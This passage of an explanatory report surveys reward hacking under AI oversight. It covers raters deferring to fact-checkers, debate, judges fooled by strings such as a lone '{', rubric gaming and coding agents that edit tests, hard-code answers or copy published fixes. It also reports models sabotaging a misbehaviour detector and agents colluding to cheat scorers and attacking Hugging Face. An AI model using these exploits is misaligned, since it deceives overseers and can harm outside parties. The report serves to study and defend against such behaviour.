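The evidence alone helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the fact-checker was right, but made raters much worse when it was wrong. The overall figure of 69.8% doesn't show this harm because it is slightly better than the figure with no help. The fact-checker's errors matter more for training, because a policy can learn to write the kind of sentence that the fact-checker gets wrong.

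Raters deferred to the fact-checker's verdicts despite repeated warnings that they could be misleading. Offering to double raters' hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate did not significantly reduce over-reliance either. The bonus improved unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, so it seems to have increased effort without making raters more sceptical of the fact-checker.

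Evidence helped raters less as they gained practice. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the evidence made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full fact-check, which included a verdict and a confidence score, made raters less accurate than having no help.

Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by using the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere. The fact-checker alone scored 87.7%, and the same combination with unaided raters scored 89.3%. Some of the two-point difference between the combinations may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to report the result, which tends to inflate the combined method's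 score.

### Critics that check each other

A single AI critic has no opponent to point out when it makes up errors. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending it, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

Jain and colleagues included a simple version, in which raters saw one fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Raters no longer over-relied on the assistant, but they didn't benefit from it either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters. Together, the two fact-checks were about twice as long as the next longest form of help, and raters may have ignored them.

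Earlier results were also mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved people's answers about long stories. Debate later did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not see. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive findings come from settings like this, where the judge lacks the source material. Debate may help there mainly by giving the judge evidence, which a set of quotations could also provide.

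*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden sources. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, small enough that chance could explain the difference between the final scores. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

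Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study paired strong models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge checked far less after receiving a critique, and accuracy didn't improve. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule,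 but the condition that the judge check the critic's claims fits the finding that Google's raters did worse when they could defer to a verdict.

None of those experiments involved training a policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as judge. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

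The critic also learned to influence the judge. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but gave it a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, a critic trained in debate will by default learn to exploit its judge.

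### Arguments too long to follow

Word limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. *AI safety via debate* had already required debates to be short and to end with the judge's opinion settled. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind, the outcome depends on who speaks last. A short debate can cover a complicated question only if the debaters break it into parts and argue about one.

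In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater divides a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is wrong, so that neither side can tell which. For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. A dishonest debater could defend "this number is prime" with a thousand claims, each stating that the number has no factor within a certain range. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell the judge which. Giving the judge more time would not help much, because the debaters can't find the error either.

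*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a theoretical remedy in which the second debater estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to identify the false one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* suggests that the two systems first try to agree or isolate the specific point where they differ, so that the judge has less to assess.

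### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Withholding the critic's verdict is the best-supported approach with human raters, though Jain and colleagues found a benefit only before raters had much practice. They showed evidence instead of a verdict, so they did not test showing the evidence first and the verdict afterwards. But they cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. A developer could therefore show the evidence, record the rater's verdict and then reveal the critic's. Comparing the rater's verdicts before and after the reveal would also measure the critic's influence.

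Using a critic from a different company is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is weaker and comes mostly from studies of AI judges rather than critics. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found family-linked preferences among AI judges in all four model families it tested, which is a reason not to have a model reviewed by another from the same family. But models from different families also make many of the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixed panels of AI judges were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges scored 89.61%, barely above the best single judge's 89.55%.

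Carro and colleagues found that variety helped more when AI judges discussed a debate before voting. Seven varied judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell slightly. The varied judges had different personas as well as different models, so the models' origins may not explain the whole gain. A developer choosing a critic should test whether it catches the policy's mistakes, whichever company made the critic.

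Questions with known answers can expose raters who copy a chatbot, and they could also serve as hidden control items for raters who work with a critic. The CriticGPT experiment used something similar, planted bugs, and showed that raters judge critiques more consistently when the errors are known. But the contractors who rated the critiques knew about the bugs, so the experiment did not test whether hidden ones keep raters alert. Hidden control items are more certain to be useful for detecting over-reliance. A developer could include correct answers with a false criticism attached and wrong answers on which the critic is silent, then count how often raters side with the critic. In Google's experiment, known answers revealed the fall from 61.5% to about 45% that overall accuracy had concealed. The developer would need to update the control items regularly with mistakes from the current policy,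 because it may learn errors in training that older items don't contain.

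## An AI judge as the only reward in mathematics training

An AI judge can also replace the human rater altogether. In mathematics, it usually compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. A program can do the same by fixed rules, but rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 90° where the reference is 0.5π. Huang and colleagues found that common rule-based graders accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, although they almost never accepted a wrong one. An AI judge recognises more of the correct answers, but it may also accept responses that contain no answer.

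### Empty answers that pass

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, a large open model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept approving them.

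The researchers then gave ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The Qwen judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. On one set of high-school problems, Claude accepted the blank space 57.7% of the time. In ordinary grading, the Qwen judge agreed with human graders nearly as well as any judge in the study, so measuring that agreement would not have revealed the problem.

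Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining smaller judges. They added 20,000 opening sentences of longer solutions, marked as wrong, to 160,000 graded examples. The retrained judges accepted the ten strings less than 1% of the time on average, though none of those strings had appeared in the added examples. Hiding the question from the judge takes less work, and it cut the Qwen judge's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, perhaps because a judge that sees the question can solve it and then credit the policy with the solution. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

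Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the small judge they had fine-tuned, which had become more accurate on a fixed test but less resistant in training. The policy mostly exploited it by answering with a lone "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The researchers then tried 13 patterns of this kind on 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time. The model it came from accepted them 23.6% of the time, yet no policy had exploited that model in training, so testing a judge for these flaws did not predict whether a policy would exploit them. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model.

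### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that the prediction needs a second number, which describes the policy. They trained with GRPO, the algorithm from the flight-booking example, which makes answers more likely if they score above their group's average. It can't reinforce a pattern that the policy never writes, or one that the judge always rejects. If the policy writes *N* responses in each training step, produces a pattern with probability *p*, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern with probability *f*, then the expected number of rewarded responses per step is

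exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

In these experiments *N* was 256, from 32 problems with eight responses each. Suppose 2% of responses claim that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts 61% of them. That gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. Suppose another 1% promise a proof without giving one, and the judge accepts 90% of those, which gives about 2.3 per step. Although the judge accepts the empty promise more often, the policy collects rewards faster from the claim about algorithms and should exploit it sooner. If each pattern were the only one, exploitation would begin around step 87 for the claim about algorithms and step 119 for the promised proof, according to the relation that the researchers fitted to their main runs.

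Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on problems with whole-number answers. The seven judges included the fine-tuned judge from the earlier study and the model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues took 13 patterns from Huang and colleagues, added "Thought process:" from Zhao and colleagues, and measured how often each judge accepted one fixed string per pattern. In each training run, the judge's verdict was the only reward for 300 steps, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct.

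The untrained policy almost never wrote these strings. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so the exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated between three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at each level. This separates how often the policy initially wrote a pattern from how readily the judge accepted it, which might otherwise be correlated.

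### Which pattern came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The researchers defined it as a rise of at least five percentage points, at two evaluations in a row, in wrong answers that matched a pattern and that the judge accepted. In all 12 runs, the first pattern to be exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy wrote it. The first pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs it was highest on neither measure.

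The false-positive rate alone predicted whether training would exploit a pattern at all nearly as well as exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.974. Exposure is most useful for predicting which pattern training will exploit first and roughly when. The researchers tested this in six further runs with only two planted patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The predictions from exposure, recorded before training, were correct about the first pattern and its time window in every run.

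However, exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict what happens after the first takeover. In three of those six runs, the other pattern later replaced the first. At the start, the judges accepted about a fifth of all responses, so a pattern accepted 61% of the time was well above its group's average. Once that pattern fills the group, the average is near 61%, and only responses that the judge accepts more often can gain. A longer run may therefore end with the pattern that exploits the judge's worst flaw, provided that the policy still occasionally produces that pattern.

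All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become more common. The advantage formula helps to explain the difference. If a judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*). Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, for an advantage of 2, and about 64% of responses to easy ones, for an advantage of 0.75. On easy problems, an empty string accepted 61% of the time would earn slightly less than the average response, so training would discourage it. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a developer should worry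 most about tasks the policy can rarely solve.

### Accurate judges and patched judges

The experiment also suggests why training exploited the fine-tuned judge and not its parent. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9%, against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while its parent did so on 13%. The earlier figures of 29.5% and 23.6% averaged several empty symbols, which hid the difference on "{", the string that mattered. With identical starting policies, training on hard problems exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and its parent in one.

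In two repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the previously dominant pattern, but a different one took over after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

xVerify, a judge trained to output only "correct" or "incorrect", did better. It accepted none of the 14 strings on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of a stronger reference model's throughout training. They suggest that a judge that writes out its reasoning is easier to manipulate, because a confident false claim can steer the reasoning before the verdict. Zhao and colleagues found that making a judge reason first and vote five times had no consistent effect. The Qwen judge's acceptance of empty strings fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of questions and rose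 from 87.6% to 95.5% on another.

These results come from one small policy, short runs and patterns that the researchers already knew about. The three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation, so the study provides little evidence about how often such tricks arise naturally. They can arise naturally, since neither of the two earlier collapses involved planted strings. Newer judges can also be vulnerable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the lone bracket on 84.7% of problems, though another 2026 model from the same developer accepted each string on at most 1.5%. Whether larger judges hold up in general is a separate question. Developers can audit a judge with relatively few samples. About 4,000 responses, or 5% of what one run generates, were enough to find every pattern that could win.

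### Grading against a rubric

Essays and medical advice have no reference answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each question. The reward is roughly the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A rubric is more specific than "rate this answer", and an empty answer should fail most of the criteria.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies regraded the answers by the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three models rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions,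 this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The mistakes were less absurd than accepting a bracket, and a human rater in a hurry might well make them too. The judges gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that addressed the right topic but didn't make the required statement. Both judges made these kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made them about seven times as often.

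The second problem was that the rubric didn't cover some faults, even when the judge applied it properly. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to what an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings and formatting, because it is easier to list these than every way an answer could go wrong. The model learned to write long answers that covered everything. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The panel consists of AI models and may have its own biases, and the researchers trained each version only once. But AI judges have often favoured longer answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred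 the original model's shorter ones.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one known bias at a time by giving a bonus to answers with a certain feature. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for particular words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for praising its own answer at step 478.

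That order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. Good answers used the favoured words slightly more often than poor ones did, so training for quality also made those words more common. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers. A policy's habits therefore change during training even before it exploits anything, and an audit of the starting policy can't detect those changes. The model trained on the self-praise bonus also became worse at following instructions, scoring 23.7% on a separate test, compared with 31.7% before any training and 33.3% after training without the bonus.

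*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, with the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one badly worded criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is included. This should help less against a trick that makes the judge lenient on every criterion, because the trick would still raise the score on whichever criteria remain.

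### Judges related to the policy

Without a reference answer, a judge may also favour writing that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to prefer the writing itself. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, but that figure includes the judges' rankings of their own answers.

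Other evidence is less uniform. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model it tested as a judge of image descriptions favoured its own, and that Qwen models favoured those of their relatives in nine of 12 pairings. However, in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of favouritism among leading models. Judges may rely less on taste when identifying a clear failure to protect a child than when rating a story. Favouritism is also hard to separate from merit, since a good model is sometimes right to prefer its own answers.

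These studies compare finished answers, but the bias has a different effect in training. If a judge added one point to everything a related policy wrote, GRPO would subtract that point with the group's average, and the training would be unaffected. The bias matters when some of the policy's answers resemble the judge's writing more than others, because training then reinforces those answers whether or not they are better. Hiding the policy's name can't prevent this. Using an unrelated judge may not either, since *Who Judges Matters* cites a finding that judges favour models that behave like them, whoever made them. Mistakes that the judge and policy share are arguably the greater danger, because the judge will reward them whatever the style. Related critics carry the same risk.

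### Tuning a judge to agree with people

Adjusting a judge until it agrees with human graders may not correct such biases, because the agreement may not carry over to other work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports trying this with a judge that scored software projects from 1 to 5. After Wahi tuned its instructions on 15 projects, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched on about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

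Some of the drop from 80% may come from the labels rather than from disagreement with people, because engineers scored only the 15 projects and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The comparison with the original instructions is more informative because it shows that the tuning gained less than six points on the full set, up from 46.3%, although the small sample had suggested a large success.

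Most of Wahi's changes to the wording made no difference or did harm. The one clear gain, from 42.6% to 51.9%, came from making the judge write its reasons before its score. But in the mathematics evidence, the most resistant judge gave no reasons. Reasoning may improve a judge's verdicts on ordinary work while also giving a policy something to manipulate.

In another of Wahi's systems, a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviewed contracts, and kept the versions that scored best. The model found that the judge was more likely to approve explanations containing certain legal keywords, so it instructed the agent to put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. No model's weights changed, so a search over instructions alone can find a judge's weakness.

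Wahi concludes that an AI judge should advise and that fixed rules should have the final say, including the power to reject changes the judge has approved. Over about fifty rounds of rewriting, the rules blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. But rules can only catch problems that somebody has thought to check for. A rule could detect a missing rubric, but the system still relied on the judge to notice when a reviewer had overlooked a three-year commitment in a contract.

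## Test suites as the reward for coding agents

In Wahi's systems, fixed rules could overrule the AI judge. Developers who train coding agents often base the whole reward on fixed rules, in the form of a test suite. The suite runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected one. The reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Flattery and confident comments don't affect the reward, because they don't change what the program returns.

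But a policy can pass the tests without doing the task. It can write code that works only on the tested inputs, change the tests or the software that runs them, or find an existing answer and copy it.

### A leap-year function and three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns true for leap years and false for other years. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 counts only if it is also divisible by 400. The suite checks that 2024 gives true and that 2023 and 1900 give false. Four possible programs would score as follows.

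| What the program treats as a leap year | Reward | Errors for the years 2001–2400 |
|---|---|---|
| Years that satisfy the full rule | 1 | 0 |
| Years divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Years divisible by 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 only | 1 | 96 |

The tests give full marks to a program that recognises only 2024 as a leap year, and none to a program that errs three times in four centuries. This mismatch between what the developer set the checker to test and what people wanted is a specification gap. More tests narrow the gap, but a policy that can read them can hard-code the answer for each tested year. Proof checkers are appealing because only a proof covers every input.

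A policy that can edit files could also change the expected value for 1900, or end the program before any test runs, which some test software counts as a success. Or it could search the computer for a finished version of the function. A copied function is correct, so it doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but the reward then reinforces searching for answers, which doesn't help on a task that nobody has solved.

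As with the AI judges in mathematics training, the incentive to cheat should be strongest on tasks that the policy can rarely solve, because a cheat that passes the tests then scores higher than the failed attempts in its group.

### Tests that contradict the task

Test results alone can't show how often a model cheats, because cheats and honest solutions both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with tests that no honest solution can pass. It uses 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source projects, with tests altered by Claude Sonnet 4. "One-off" versions contain one wrong expected value, and "conflicting" versions contain two tests that require different results for the same input. The agents' instructions were to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and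 stop and explain if a test was faulty, so any pass counts as a cheat.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. The 76% may include some honest confusion, since the model could mistake a single wrong value for a detail that the description left out. Such confusion is less likely when two tests contradict each other.

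Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a test's inputs, counted its own calls so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time, or returned an object defined to equal anything it was compared with. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Blocking one method will therefore help much more with some models than with others.

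Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found that newer models still cheat on ImpossibleBench: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each cheated on 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. Cheating rates thus depend heavily on the setting, and a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

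These benchmarks test finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models that share the same initial training, using tasks that an agent could complete honestly. DeepSeek-V3, which learned its later skills mainly by imitating examples, exploited a flaw in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. In one case, it had to train and evaluate a predictive model. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The comparison is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging cheating, but the models' later training also differed in other ways.

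### What else a model learns from cheating

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary bad actors and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

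Nobody had trained the model to do these things. RLHF only partly fixed the problem. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, which a safety test based on conversation would have missed.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on ImpossibleBench's 103 algorithm problems and described two exploits in the model's instructions: ending the program before the tests ran, and hard-coding the expected results. After 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. They also misbehaved more in staged scenarios, including one in which an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed showed no comparable rise in misbehaviour.

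Both experiments gave hints that made cheating easy to learn, and in the Llama experiment cheating was the only way to earn reward. Most real training tasks have an honest solution, so the effect there may be weaker. An AI model also judged the Llama models' behaviour in these scenarios. Still, two teams using different models found that rewarding a model for cheating on tests can change its behaviour in ways unrelated to code.

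Anthropic's remedy was "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deceit. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication they cite found no measurable benefit. Even when inoculation works, it only limits the side effects of learning to cheat, and the test suite remains as easy to cheat as before.

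The permission also seems to work only if it is given during training. Jose and Stastny tried giving it beforehand by training Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents or the permission.

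### Looking up the answer

Cursor's commercial training run for its Composer 2.5 model produced subtler exploits. Cursor's live sessions use programmers' reactions as feedback, but much of Composer 2.5's training used artificial tasks with tests as the reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind, in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and Composer has to rebuild it so that the feature's tests pass.

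The removal sometimes left traces. Composer found a cache left by a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format, and recovered the signature (name and inputs) of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library. Cursor doesn't say how often this happened or what it changed in response.

It is debatable whether recovering a function's signature is cheating. Tests may call the function by its exact name, and an engineer who found that name in a cache would probably use it. But the tests give the same reward for recovering deleted code as for writing it, and the developer created the task to teach the agent to write code.

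Agents also look up complete answers when the environment allows it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor's Naman Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark also built from the histories of software projects. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's bundled history for the future change that fixed the bug. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

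When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5's fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's barely changed. Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the problems it looked up, but looking up an answer is often quicker. It had retrieved the fix for about 55 tasks in every 100 (0.63 × 87.1), so if it could solve none of those alone, its score should have dropped to about 32%. Jain doesn't report the auditor's accuracy, and errors by the auditor would change this estimate.

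### When cheating decides the score

By mid-2026, cheating was common enough to make some capability measurements unusable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The result depended on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited a bug or used a forbidden strategy.

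| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust.

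GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such overt misbehaviour, and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

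In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity challenges called ExploitGym attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to a summary by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the messages concerned "impossible" challenges and ways to make the automated scorer accept false solutions. The investigators judged that the attack grew out of these efforts and that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked (report quoted in SC Magazine UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

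This is a judgement about motives, based on transcripts and messages from a brief investigation. The agents were also taking a test, so we can't tell from the incident what rewards had led them to behave this way. Still, it shows that agents may go well outside the assigned task to learn about a scorer, and that doing so can harm people with no connection to the test.

### Tests that reject correct code

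Test suites also reject correct programs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

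In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

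OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Some tests were too lenient rather than too strict. For 9.4% of the tasks, the issue the engineers named most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass.

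In training, tests that are too strict withhold rewards from good work and also encourage cheating. When the tests require a specific name that the problem description doesn't give, a model that has seen the official fix knows it, while an honest solver has to guess. OpenAI found evidence of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model used release notes it remembered to supply a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

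Opus 4.8's original score of 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro is further evidence of this. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 17 of the 30 broken tasks in every 100. Lenient tests probably account for only about nine of those. Some of the others may have been good guesses, but copying the official fix would pass even a test that rejects other correct solutions. A developer who wants less cheating should therefore also remove such tests.

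### Hiding tests and sealing the environment

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents almost never passed the impossible SWE-bench tasks, but they also solved fewer of the original, possible ones. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing. Agents could still write code that handled only the tested cases.

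Hidden tests can still influence what a policy learns because they determine the reward. If a program that handles only common inputs passes, training reinforces it even if the policy has never seen the tests. An agent may also try to extract the tests from the system that runs them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in its submissions to METR.

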